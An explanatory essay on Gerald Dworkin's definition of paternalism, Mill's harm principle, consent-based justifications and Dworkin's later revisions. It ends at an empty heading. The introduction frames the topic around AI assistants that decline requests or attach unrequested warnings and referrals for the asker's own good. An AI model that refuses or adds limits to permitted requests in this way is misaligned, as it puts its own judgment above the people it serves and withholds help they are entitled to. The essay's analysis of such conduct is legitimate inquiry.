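# Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism and whether AI refusals meet it

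## The 1972 definition: interfering with liberty for a person's own good

Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. Seat belt laws are a standard example because they restrict the same drivers they protect. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave one of the most quoted definitions in moral and legal philosophy in his essay *Paternalism*, published in *The Monist* in 1972. He defined paternalism, roughly, as "interference with a person's liberty of action" for reasons that refer "exclusively" to that person's own good, welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values.

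Gerald Dworkin, born in 1937, is an emeritus professor at the University of California, Davis, and is not related to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He wrote the essay about legislation, but the question of paternalism now also comes up with AI assistants, which sometimes decline a request, or answer it with a warning or a referral, because a direct answer might hurt the person asking. Dworkin's definition tries to specify what counts as interference and whose good the reasons must concern, and whether these responses are paternalistic depends on both.

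### Mill's principle, and the half of it Dworkin examines

The essay starts from a passage in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill proposed "one very simple principle" to govern when society may compel individuals: it may use its power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill counted both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion as coercion, so the principle applies to more than the state. He exempted children, and also whole societies that he considered too backward to improve through free discussion.

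Mill thought that when a man is about to do something foolish, others have good reason to argue with him, try to persuade him or plead with him, but not to force him or make him suffer if he goes ahead. Dworkin's quotation of the passage ends just before that sentence, but his definition makes much the same distinction, because advice alone, however unwelcome, leaves people free to do whatever they could do before.

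Dworkin begins by arguing that Mill states at least two principles. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, which Dworkin assumes nobody disputes except perhaps extreme pacifists and anarchists. The second, negative principle is that a person's own good is never a good enough reason. The whole essay is about this negative principle, which Dworkin eventually rejects as too absolute. He argues that some paternalism is justified and can be identified by considering what rational people would consent to.

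### Taking the definition apart

Dworkin illustrates interference with sixteen restrictions that existed when he wrote. Eleven are laws that attach a criminal or civil penalty to conduct such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty, attempting suicide, gambling, duelling, and lending above a maximum rate of interest. The other five make it "difficult or impossible for people to carry out their plans" in other ways. For example, courts will not uphold a contract for perpetual servitude, and a man charged with assault cannot defend himself by showing that his victim agreed to it. Every example involves the law, but the wording of the definition does not confine paternalism to governments.

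Under the 1972 definition, paternalism must interfere with a person's liberty of action, meaning their freedom to act as they choose without others getting in the way. A doctor who lies to a patient about a diagnosis fits this definition badly, because the lie doesn't forbid the patient to do anything. Dworkin's later definition adds interference with autonomy to cover such cases.

The rest of the definition concerns reasons, and its awkward word is "exclusively". Dworkin concedes that pure examples are hard to find, because people can defend almost any law on several grounds. In his example, a legislature might require motorcycle helmets purely to protect riders, and someone who detests paternalism might still support the law for reasons unrelated to the riders' good. The Rhode Island Supreme Court had recently given one such reason, namely that injured riders might become a cost to the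 public.

The case was *State ex rel. Colvin v. Lombardi* (1968). The police had charged a man with riding through Narragansett without the helmet that a 1967 statute required, and one of the questions before the court was whether the state could "protect people from the consequences of their own carelessness". Justice Powers, writing for the court, made the remark about "public charges" only in passing, while supposing that the legislature was concerned only with the rider's safety. He then gave a different reason, that a stone thrown up by a passing vehicle or a windblown branch could make an unprotected rider lose control and become a "menace to other vehicles on the highway". That is harm to others in Mill's sense, and it would have supported Dworkin's point better than the remark he quoted.

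Dworkin calls the public-cost reasoning "very dubious" without saying why. One likely problem is that nearly anything people do to damage themselves can cost the public something, so if that cost is enough to make conduct other people's business, Mill's principle protects hardly any conduct. The reasoning also fits poorly with Rhode Island's current helmet rule, which covers riders under twenty-one and anyone in the first year of a first license. A forty-year-old's head injury costs the public no less than a twenty-year-old's, so the rule looks much more like concern for the young and inexperienced.

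Dworkin puts the helmet law at the top of his list even though he has just shown that it has other defenses. This makes the most sense if "paternalistic" describes a law together with a particular reason for it. On that reading, the helmet law is paternalistic when someone defends it as protecting the rider, but not when a court defends it as protecting the driver behind. This does not settle what to say about a legislature that acts for the rider's sake when other sufficient reasons are available. Dworkin raised that case again, as an open question, in his later entry on *Paternalism* for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

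### Pure and impure paternalism

Some of the sixteen examples do not fit the definition as it stands. A licensing law, for instance, restricts unlicensed practitioners to protect patients. Dworkin therefore distinguishes pure from impure paternalism. Pure paternalism restricts the freedom of exactly the people it is meant to benefit, as when the state makes passengers wear seat belts or compels a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion. In impure paternalism, the only way to protect one group is to restrict others as well. The main example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

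Dworkin himself raises an obvious objection to the idea of impure paternalism. If cigarettes make people ill, the manufacturer is harming others, and the state may stop him for the same reason it stops a factory from poisoning the air. On this view, stopping him isn't paternalistic, and there are no cases of impure paternalism.

Dworkin answers that the two harms come about differently. People who live near the factory breathe its smoke whether they like it or not, while smokers could choose to avoid the harm, which cannot happen without "the active cooperation of the victim". He thinks that pretending the two cases are alike would be mistaken in theory and hypocritical in practice, since the cigarette maker can at least reply that no one is complaining. Impure paternalism may even need stronger arguments than pure paternalism does, because the manufacturer loses some of his liberty through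 a restriction that is not even meant to benefit him.

How far this holds depends on what the smoker knows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin says that the consumer consents to the harm, "assuming the relevant information is available to him". A smoker without that information looks more like the factory's neighbor, and the argument for stopping the manufacturer then looks more like an ordinary argument about harm to others.

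Impure paternalism restricts the people it is meant to benefit as well as others. Dworkin's summary is that paternalism will "always involve limitations on the liberty of some individuals in their own interests", and may restrict other people too. The smoker loses the chance to buy cigarettes under the ban, and the patient loses the chance to hire a cheap practitioner without a license. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism"*, a handout from a 2012 course on the philosophy of law, explains the cigarette case in the same way, with the state regulating the seller to keep the buyer from a voluntary purchase.

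### What Dworkin leaves out

The same requirement explains why Dworkin does not count truth-in-advertising rules as paternalistic. Such a rule compels a lender to state the true rate of interest for the borrower's benefit, but impure paternalism requires more than compelling one party for another's good. The borrower can still take out any loan on offer, and has lost only the liberty to apply without knowing the rate. Dworkin says that calling this a loss stretches the point "beyond good sense". He does count a cap on interest rates as paternalistic, because it stops a borrower who knows the rate and wants the loan anyway.

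Dworkin excludes "Pure Food and Drug legislation" from paternalism along with honest advertising rules, which is harder to accept. The exclusion works for labeling rules, which inform people, but not for the parts of drug laws that keep products off the shelves. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the Food and Drug Administration's control over which drugs reach the market as impure paternalism, and Dworkin's own encyclopedia entry includes bans on the sale of ineffective or harmful drugs among its opening examples.

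Dworkin's definition also excludes benefits in kind, but for a different reason. When a government hands out food or housing instead of money because it expects the recipients to spend the money badly, its reasoning is clearly paternalistic. Dworkin accepts this but excludes the practice because he sees no interference with anyone's liberty. He says the same of an insurance plan that omits a $1,000 deductible on the ground that the people who would choose it could least afford it. Under his definition, an act done for paternalistic reasons is paternalistic only if it also interferes with liberty.

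Dworkin discusses limits on working hours at the greatest length. A law that forbids anyone to work more than forty hours a week can serve workers who all want a shorter week but may be unable to get it individually. A critic might say that such workers could agree on shorter hours among themselves, so the law must be imposing someone else's idea of their interests. Dworkin replies by quoting Mill's remark in the *Principles of Political Economy* that some laws exist "not to overrule the judgment of individuals" about their own interest "but to give effect to that judgment".

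MIT OpenCourseWare presents this as a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each person's best move leaves everyone worse off. If two workers both refuse to work more than forty hours a week, each gets a payoff of 5. If both are willing to work more, each gets 2. If only one is willing, that worker gets 6 and the other gets 1. Each worker gains a point by accepting the longer week, whatever the other does (6 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 1), but when both accept it, each gets 2 instead of 5. A legal maximum gives both workers the 5 they already wanted.

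The argument works only where workers want the limit, and Dworkin does not deny that some such laws have paternalistic motives. A few people will prefer to work sixty hours whatever others do. The law overrules them to protect the arrangement their colleagues want, so even for them this defense of the law is not paternalistic.

From the hours case, Dworkin draws another possible definition, that paternalism is coercion in pursuit of "a good which is not recognized as such" by the people it is meant to benefit. He thinks this is close to what Mill was attacking, but he rejects it. Motorcyclists already recognize that avoiding a head injury is good, so a helmet law doesn't pursue a good they fail to recognize. They may simply value the pleasure of riding without a helmet more, or underestimate the chance of a crash.

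### Withholding cash and withholding enforcement

Dworkin classifies two similar cases differently and does not discuss the difficulty. A government that gives a family food instead of cash and a court that treats a contract as void both withhold a form of help, possibly for the person's own good, and neither threatens anyone with a penalty. Yet Dworkin counts unenforceable contracts as paternalism but not benefits in kind. MIT OpenCourseWare raises the same difficulty by asking whether laws about which contracts courts will uphold "involve coercion" at all.

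Dworkin uses Mill's example of a man who sells himself into slavery. If the contract were valid, as Pérez Salazar points out in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (2021), the master could call on the public authorities to catch the man when he ran away. Because the contract is void, the authorities will not chase him. He can still serve his master for life if he wishes, but he cannot bind himself to do so. Pérez Salazar quotes the philosopher C. L. Ten, who defended Mill's conclusion with an argument that supports denying such contracts legal recognition but "does not prohibit a person from voluntarily becoming a lifelong slave".

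One could argue that a person who loses the ability to make a binding contract loses real liberty, while a family given a food parcel instead of cash loses nothing comparable. *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law*, offers some support for this. Hart argued that the rules for making valid contracts, wills and marriages give people legal powers, or "facilities for realizing their wishes", rather than orders. Only the legal system can supply these powers, so a person whose contract it will not recognize cannot get them elsewhere, while a family that gets food can still spend whatever money it has. But a destitute family has no money to spend, and its plans fail just as surely. Hart's point also supports the opposite conclusion. If contract rules are a service the state provides, refusing that service resembles refusing the cash more than it resembles a fine.

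Entitlement better explains Dworkin's sorting. Perhaps adults have a claim to have their voluntary agreements enforced, but no claim to receive welfare as money. MacKay (2019) considers the welfare half of this idea in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*. If I owe you $50 and repay you with a $50 gift card for the local bookstore, I arguably limit your liberty, because the cash was yours. MacKay replies that my failure to pay limits your liberty, and the gift card itself does no harm. Anyone who uses the analogy to show that in-kind welfare is paternalistic has also assumed what they needed to prove, that people are entitled to cash. Appealing to entitlement is circular for contracts too, because Mill and his critics disagree about whether anyone has a right to have a slavery contract enforced.

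One could give up the distinction and count both. Cholbi (2017), in *The Anti-Paternalist Case For Unconditional Basic Income Provision*, grants that handing out goods does not look like interference, but argues that the interference is "comparative but real" because recipients have fewer options than they would with cash. MIT OpenCourseWare lists subsidies in kind as pure paternalism, which contradicts the essay. But if having fewer options than some more generous arrangement would have given is enough for interference, then almost any gift that comes in a particular form interferes with the person who receives it.

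Giving up the contract cases instead would be a smaller loss than it seems. According to course notes from Pomona College, the members of a society may not want to take part in enforcing wicked contracts, and this reason would stand even if they rejected paternalism entirely. A court's refusal on that ground would fall outside Dworkin's definition, whether or not it counts as interference, because the court would not be acting for the person's own good. But this reasoning does not cover a judge who voids the contract purely for the would-be slave's sake, which is the case the example depends on.

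Of these answers, entitlement best matches how Dworkin himself sorts cases, and an example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also suggests it. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money and leaves that child's share to another child, with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The first child "has no legal claim on the inheritance", and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty. But if withholding something counts as interference depending on whether the person has a claim to it, we have to settle what people are owed before we can apply the definition. Dworkin accepts this, writing that where a case depends on whether someone has a right, "the concept is not purely descriptive".

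## Consent as the limit on justified paternalism

In the second half of his essay, Dworkin turns from what paternalism is to when it is justified. He first asks why Mill, a utilitarian who judged rules by how much good they do, allowed almost no exceptions to the rule against paternalism. Utilitarians usually allow exceptions, and Mill allowed them to the rules against lying and breaking faith. Dworkin attributes this difference to Mill's reliance on two different arguments, and he thinks neither supports a complete ban.

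### Mill's two arguments

The utilitarian argument starts from the claim that restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it has to justify it. If a man's conduct affects no one else, the justification must be his own good. Mill then claims that compulsion either fails to advance that good or does more harm than it prevents. It follows that a man's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him.

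Mill's argument depends almost entirely on the claim about compulsion. He defended it by saying that ordinary people know and care about their own circumstances far more than anyone else does, while society has to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the case. Dworkin quotes Hart's complaint that this gives the average person the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed". Mill admitted exceptions when he wrote about economics. He thought that the people who most need to become wiser usually want it least, and that people judge badly when they bind themselves irrevocably for the distant future. He concluded there only that anyone who wants the government to intervene must make a strong case. Dworkin thinks the utilitarian argument against paternalism can establish no more than that. Whether a seat belt law does more good than harm is a factual question,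 and sometimes such a law will do more good.

Mill's other argument is based on the value of choosing for oneself. He wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. Coercing adults for their own good, even when they choose foolishly, denies that they are independent agents. This argument could support an absolute ban on paternalism, but Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, which he thought should not be allowed.

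Mill defended the exception partly by arguing that a slave's staying with his master is no evidence that slavery suits him. Dworkin calls this a mistake because the law blocks the original choice to become a slave, which the man makes freely and may be right about. The better reason is that the contract would destroy his liberty to make future choices. So even someone who values choice for its own sake can accept restricting one choice to protect many later ones.

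Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, took Dworkin to favor restrictions that help people lead rationally ordered lives, and disagreed. Arneson separates freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for them. Stopping someone from selling himself into slavery may leave him with more options, but it still takes a decision away from him. One can reply that a slave also loses the right to decide, so the ban protects his autonomy over the rest of his life. That reply doesn't do much to justify restrictions on cigarettes or riding without a helmet, because people who take those risks usually go on making their own decisions. Dworkin needs a further justification for these restrictions, and he looks for it in consent.

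### The parent's wager

Dworkin starts with children, since almost everyone accepts some paternalism toward them. Children lack some of the capacities that fully rational decisions require, such as the ability to put off gratification for long. But there are limits to what parents may do for a child's good. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent" that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. He calls this future-oriented consent, because it concerns what the child will come to welcome.

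Dworkin does not extend the idea to adults in the way some idealist philosophers did. They argued that adults can be as ignorant and irrational as children, so forcing an adult to do what he would do if he were fully rational follows his "real will" and does not interfere with his freedom. Dworkin rejects this, citing Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, and sees no advantage in hiding the interference. He keeps only the basic idea of consent, which he calls "the only acceptable way of trying to delimit an area of justified paternalism".

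This later approval has a limited role in Dworkin's account, which readers sometimes miss. Husak's *Paternalism and Consent* treats it as Dworkin's key to justifying paternalism in general. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) reads him more accurately, noting that he appeals to consent in the case of children but "does not follow up this lead". Carter follows it up herself by making actual consent the foundation for justifying paternalism. Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) quotes her condition, which is that the person must explicitly consent beforehand, explicitly consent afterwards, or at least be disposed to consent afterwards if someone asks or supplies a relevant piece of information.

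If later approval can justify an intervention, the person intervening may be able to manufacture that approval. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into approving of whatever he has done to them. Chwang replies that the scientist could just as easily brainwash them into agreeing beforehand, and nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. In both cases the approval doesn't count because the scientist has bypassed the victim's reason. By contrast, if I stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge, he can still judge for himself whether I was right.

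This answers the brainwashing case, but ordinary upbringing is a harder one. Parents restrict their children and teach them the values by which they will later judge those restrictions. Both good parents and members of a cult do this. Chwang says that some ways of causing approval are legitimate and others aren't, but admits that he leaves the difference "nebulous". Until someone specifies it, a grown child's approval is weak evidence that the parents were right, because they had so much influence over the outcome of their own wager.

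Husak thinks later approval is irrelevant. He imagines a father who withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy until Billy eats his vegetables. The father has to decide now, so it doesn't help him to hear that whether he is justified depends on what Billy will think someday. Billy may change his mind several times, or die before he forms an opinion. Chwang answers that the father can act on what he reasonably expects, just as a surgeon can when someone has tricked her into believing that her patient agreed to an operation. Dworkin's word "wager" fits this answer, because a bet can be reasonable even if it loses.

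But the father would still be right to insist on the vegetables even if he could foresee that Billy would grow up stubborn and resent them for the rest of his life. Billy's expected approval therefore can't be what justifies him. With adults, an expected objection seems to matter more. C. L. Ten, in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, says that if the man at the bridge condemns his rescuer afterwards, the rescue was still justified, provided the rescuer did not know that he would object. Ten adds that any further interference would be wrong.

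### Odysseus at the mast

Sometimes people agree in advance to let others restrain them. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' songs will enchant him, so he commands his men to tie him to the mast and to refuse any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks the men have fairly strong justification for ignoring his pleas, even if he says he has changed his mind, because he wanted to guard against just such a change. A man who asks a friend to refuse him something when he is later tempted gives the same kind of prior consent. So would someone who told an AI assistant in advance to turn down certain requests.

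Husak tentatively holds that even here, actual consent is irrelevant to whether paternalism is justified, no matter when the person gives it. On this view, the crew should keep Odysseus tied up because the songs have robbed him of his judgment, even if he never ordered them to. That seems right about Odysseus, but the man who fears temptation may be sane when he asks for the thing he swore off, and a friend who refused him without having been asked to would be meddling. Husak allows for this by suggesting that consent, if it matters at all, affects who may interfere.

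Prior consent cannot justify most paternalistic laws. Motorcyclists, for example, did not ask the legislature to make them wear helmets. At most, Dworkin says, citizens consent to a system of elected government that may protect their interests in certain limited ways. This is close to a blank check, so he looks for limits by asking what fully rational people would agree to. Because we all know that we are sometimes ignorant or irrational, it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" against our own mistakes. Dworkin's case for paternalism toward adults rests mainly on this hypothetical consent, which does not require anyone to have actually agreed to a particular policy.

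### The driver who looks back

Rational people would presumably want to protect goods such as health, which they need for almost anything else they might want. But health can conflict with other values. A Christian Scientist may care more about avoiding a blood transfusion than about staying alive. Dworkin therefore has to ask whether people can weigh competing values irrationally.

Dworkin compares two drivers who don't wear seat belts. One knows the statistics and insists that the bother of fastening a belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin is inclined to call this irrational, assuming the man has ordinary plans and commitments, isn't trying to hurt himself, and doesn't enjoy danger. The other driver is Dworkin, who weighs the risk and the bother roughly as people who buckle up do, but doesn't act on his conclusion. A law that made Dworkin wear a belt would be easier to defend, because it would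 not impose on him any value he doesn't already hold.

Dworkin defends interfering with a driver who doesn't fasten his seat belt because he dislikes the bother. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, of a man who thinks he will float upwards if he jumps out of a window. Most of us would hold this man back by force, since he doesn't want to be injured and is only wrong about the facts. The driver has his facts right, but Dworkin argues that a serious accident would change his mind, and that he would then concede that fastening the belt had been only a small nuisance. Dworkin introduced the idea of later endorsement when discussing children, and here he uses it as evidence that an adult has misjudged his own values.

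The driver's regret is weak evidence, because Dworkin imagines him looking back only after a crash. Most people who skip the belt will never have a serious crash and could look back without regret on years of slightly greater convenience. People who lose a bet often wish they hadn't made it, even when the odds were good. A badly injured mountain climber might regret climbing too, but Dworkin does not want to ban climbing. He also acknowledges that we are more reluctant to consent to interference when the disagreement is about values than about facts.

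Dworkin concedes more generally that a dispute about what rational people would accept may be "a disguised version of evaluative and normative disagreement". When he says that the driver's hatred of inconvenience does not seem "comprehensible or reasonable", he may only mean that he doesn't share it. Arneson makes the related complaint that tests of whether a choice is voluntary often turn into tests of whether it is rational, although an impulsive choice can still express someone's settled character.

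Dworkin's best reply is that he judges the driver by the driver's own plans and predicts that we will find an inconsistency somewhere in the driver's calculations. Someone who pays thousands of dollars extra for a safer car but won't take two seconds to buckle a seat belt does seem to be making a mistake by his own standards. If we find no inconsistency, though, it's hard to see what Dworkin could point to except a difference in values.

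### Which decisions people would insure against

Dworkin thinks rational people would be most willing to accept protection from decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, especially those that damage the ability to make reasoned choices later. Irreversibility alone is not enough. He notes that learning chess might permanently use up some of his free time without endangering his whole way of life. Even heroin is less clear than it seems, because an addict with a cheap and adequate supply might be able to carry on with his normal plans. The argument may therefore cover fewer cases than expected.

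Rational people might also want protection from decisions they make under extreme psychological or social pressure. Dworkin's example is suicide, which is irreversible and which people usually attempt when they are not thinking clearly. He sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban, but he thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period, like the one for couples who file for divorce. He also imagines a Suicide Board of a psychologist and a member the applicant picks. The board would have to meet and talk with the applicant, but the applicant would not need its approval. Dworkin says that if no such arrangement were practical, we might have to conclude that there should be no restriction.

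Other decisions involve dangers that people don't know about or don't fully appreciate. Dworkin describes three smokers to show that these call for different responses:

- A smoker who doesn't know how smoking affects his health needs education and warnings.
- A smoker who knows the facts and wants to quit, but lacks the willpower, can be coerced without imposing a good on him that he rejects. The practical trouble is that a law would also restrict smokers who don't want to quit.
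- A smoker who knows the facts but discounts them, because the illness is years away, doesn't want anyone to stop him. To justify interfering, one would have to show that he would stop if he weighed the facts accurately.

Dworkin worries that this kind of reasoning could justify banning every very dangerous activity, including mountain climbing and car racing. He insists that a person is entitled to take some risks with his life, "even very great ones". To decide which risks these are, he considers how much a restriction takes away and how important the activity is to the person. Requiring a seat belt hardly affects the use or enjoyment of a car, whereas banning mountain climbing takes away the whole activity, which may be central to how a climber thinks of himself. Dworkin concludes that we would most readily consent to paternalism that improves a person's ability to consider and carry out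 his own decisions.

Dworkin thinks rational people would distrust the legislators who carry out an interference, even one they would agree to, and he cites the history of American drug laws as a reason. He therefore adds two safeguards, one of which is a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. They must show exactly what harm they want to prevent and how likely it is, while citizens never have to prove that their conduct is safe. Dworkin adapts a maxim of criminal law, saying "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". His ratio is less protective than the one in William Blackstone's version, the best known, which sets ten guilty people going free against one innocent person suffering.

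The other safeguard is the principle of the least restrictive alternative. If society can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. This could count against Dworkin's own favorite example, penalizing people who don't wear seat belts. Husak mentions seat belts that buckle automatically when the door closes but that passengers can unbuckle. If these protect people as well as a penalty does, Dworkin's principle would seem to require them instead.

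### Is hypothetical consent consent?

Dworkin's case for restricting adults still depends on an agreement that nobody has made. Husak objects that "hypothetical consent simply is not actual consent". Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for thirst. He also sets out the objection that hypothetical consent is redundant. If rational people would agree to a policy, they must have reasons for agreeing, such as the injuries it prevents, and those reasons seem to justify the policy on their own.

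Enoch nevertheless thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He imagines two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions and would both refuse them if awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Giving her the transfusion seems worse, because her faith is central to who she is, while he may regard his fear as something to get over. We can respect people's deepest commitments by asking what they would agree to if we set aside desires they don't identify with. Her hypothetical refusal matters because the commitment is her own, even if her doctor doesn't think Christian Science gives anyone a good reason to refuse blood.

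But people also care about having the final say. In Enoch's example, a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. The salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

This gives Dworkin a partial defense. The smoker who wants to quit is like the patient with the fear of needles, and stopping him may serve what he really cares about. The driver who has thought about seat belts and refuses them is more like the father asking for salt. He has decided against wearing one, even if Dworkin could say that rational people would agree to the belt law. Enoch's defense also depends on a particular person's commitments, while Dworkin asks about fully rational people in general, who may not share them.

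One could instead ask whether an interference is reasonable, without appealing to consent. Husak does this with five criteria: the interference is minor, its aim is valuable, it is likely to work, the person is badly placed to decide, and whoever interferes stands in the right relationship to them. He grants that rational people might agree to paternalism under these conditions, but denies that their actual consent is what justifies it. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that even the best consent-based defenses of overriding voluntary choices ultimately rest on beneficence, the aim of doing people good. He wants policymakers to openly weigh the benefits against the lost liberty.

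Most of Dworkin's judgments would stay the same under this change, since he already considers how severe a danger is and how little a restriction burdens people. The climber's freedom would be less secure. Someone weighing benefits against liberty might accept a ban on climbing if it saved enough lives, whereas Dworkin would first have to explain why a rational person who loved climbing would agree to it.

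## How Dworkin and others revised the definition

Dworkin revised his definition largely because the 1972 wording left out cases like a doctor lying to a dying patient to spare her distress. In *Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts* (1983), he addressed his critics' complaint that interference with liberty is too narrow a test. He thought this test had been reasonable for an essay about state coercion, but doctors, parents and teachers can also be paternalistic, and they seldom use force.

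He gave other examples without coercion. A parent writes a will that keeps a child from inheriting an estate before age thirty. A psychiatrist tells a teenage patient that he must inform her parents of her drug use. A professor won't recommend a doctoral student to a certain university because the student would be "out of his league" there.

### From broken rules to usurped decisions

The philosopher Bernard Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver had already proposed a broader definition, in which paternalism involves breaking a moral rule for someone's benefit. This covers the lying doctor, since there is a moral rule against deceiving people. Alemany García (2005), in *El concepto y la justificación del paternalismo*, reports Dworkin's counterexample of a husband who knows that his wife is suicidal and hides his own sleeping pills. Dworkin considers this paternalistic, but the husband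 breaks no moral rule by doing so. He doesn't violate his wife's rights either, because she has no right to his pills, so defining paternalism as a violation of rights would also exclude this case.

The wife would presumably object to what her husband does, and Dworkin considered whether that is what makes it paternalistic. He decided this test would count too many acts as paternalistic. Suppose a father wants his daughter to study law, and she refuses because she is sure she would outdo him as a lawyer and that this would hurt him. She acts against his wishes for his own good, but she doesn't substitute her judgment for his.

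Dworkin concluded that paternalism must violate a person's autonomy by usurping their decisions, either by stopping them from doing what they have decided to do or by interfering with how they decide. A doctor who lies to a patient about her prognosis does the latter, because a patient who believes the lie will plan the rest of her life around it. Dworkin added that any method of influence can be used paternalistically.

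The argument depends on a distinction between autonomy and liberty. Alemany García explains that Dworkin's book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of deeper values. Deceiving someone can violate their autonomy without restricting their liberty. Odysseus's crew restrict his liberty by keeping him tied to the mast, but they support his effort to direct his own life.

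### The three-condition analysis

Dworkin gave a more formal definition in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, first published in 2002. In Dworkin's current wording, X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing or omitting something when:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does not have Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

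The consent condition does not require Y to object. A patient who doesn't know her doctor is lying has neither agreed to the lie nor refused it. Dworkin leaves open whether an act is paternalistic if Y consents but X doesn't know it. The 1972 definition had no consent condition, so restraint could count as paternalistic even when the person had asked for it. The newer analysis seems to exclude the case of Odysseus's crew, and according to Alemany García, writers on paternalism generally do not count such arrangements as paternalistic either.

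The condition about X's reasons has changed since 2002, when Dworkin wrote that X acts "just because Z will improve the welfare of Y". Taken literally, this requires the act to help. A doctor whose comforting lie left the patient worse off would then not have acted paternalistically, which can't be what Dworkin meant. By 2014, Dworkin required only that X believe the act will help. He had also changed the entry's opening sentence, which used to describe paternalism as interference "justified by" a claim about the person's good and now says "defended or motivated by" one.

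The 2014 text also asks whether the condition is too strong, since people often interfere for several reasons. Suppose a woman hides her pills from her husband partly for his sake and partly so that their children won't lose their father. The analysis does not count this as paternalism because she does not act only for his good, but her husband could make much the same complaint if she did. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, requires only that a restriction be "primarily" for the person's good, which seems closer to how people use the word "paternalism".

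Legislatures raise a harder problem, because they may act for one reason when another would have been enough. Peter de Marneffe's *Avoiding Paternalism* (2006) defines a policy that limits people's liberty as paternalistic if non-paternalistic reasons cannot fully justify it and the government adopts it only because someone in the political process takes a paternalistic reason as sufficient. Suppose every legislator votes for a helmet law purely to protect riders, but the danger that an unprotected rider will swerve into other vehicles would justify the law by itself. The law is paternalistic on Dworkin's analysis but not on de Marneffe's. De Marneffe's definition helps us decide whether to keep the law, but it means that people who disagree about whether the danger to other drivers justifies the law must also disagree about whether it is paternalistic.

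Later revisions did not change the three conditions. In 2017, Dworkin expanded the discussion of nudges, which are ways of presenting options that shift people's choices without forbidding any option. The next version, dated to 2020 in Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Gerald Dworkin*, added a section on paternalistic lies.

In a 2013 chapter on how to define paternalism, Dworkin repeats the three conditions with the older "just because" wording and mistakenly cites his 1972 essay for them. That essay instead defines paternalism in a single sentence that mentions neither autonomy nor consent. The chapter's wording is much closer to the 2002 encyclopedia entry.

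### Lies, pills and a bequest

The encyclopedia entry lists lying among the clear cases of interference, but the newer section on lies is less certain. Dworkin points out that if autonomy means reflecting on one's goals and values, a lie undermines it only when the lie concerns those goals or values, such as a lie that persuades someone that politeness mostly causes misery. A lie about how to achieve a goal makes success less likely but leaves the capacity to reflect intact. Someone who takes the wrong medicine because of false information about it may still have chosen autonomously. Otherwise, every choice that failed through ignorance would lack autonomy.

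The lying doctor is an especially awkward case, because she may only want to keep her patient from becoming depressed, not to influence any choice. Dworkin concludes that lying interferes with "something significant" about people's choices and actions, but he thinks more work is needed to say exactly what.

The example that led Dworkin to add autonomy to the definition is therefore not a clear violation of autonomy in his own sense. His 1983 phrase about how people reach their decisions fits the example better. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) uses a similar condition, that the paternalist "limits Q's liberty or interferes with Q's decision-making". He intends it to cover misinformation and manipulation. A patient who expects to recover because her doctor lied to her may put off writing a will or making peace with her brother. The lie affects those decisions even if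 the doctor was thinking only about her mood.

Dworkin has also become less sure that hiding sleeping pills is paternalistic. In 1983 he was confident enough to use the case against Gert and Culver. In the encyclopedia, where a wife hides her pills from her husband, he says that she may meet the conditions about consent and motive, but asks whether she limits her husband's liberty or autonomy at all.

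Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes a similar case that seems much easier to classify. Fatima is losing her hearing because she loves loud concerts and won't wear earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't get to a show, and Groll calls this a paradigmatic case of paternalism. The main difference is that the keys belong to Fatima, whereas the pills belong to the wife who hides them. If interference means taking away something a person is entitled to, only Rob interferes. Both he and the wife interfere if it means stopping people from carrying out their decisions, which is how Dworkin described usurping a decision in 1983.

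Dworkin's two examples about inheritance are difficult to reconcile for the same reason. He called it paternalism when a parent's will makes a child wait until thirty to inherit, but he sees no interference by the father in his encyclopedia example, who leaves one child's share to a sibling. Both parents are deciding what to do with their own property, and both doubt that the child can manage it. If the father does not interfere because the child has no legal claim to the property, it is hard to see why the other parent does.

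### Soft and hard paternalism

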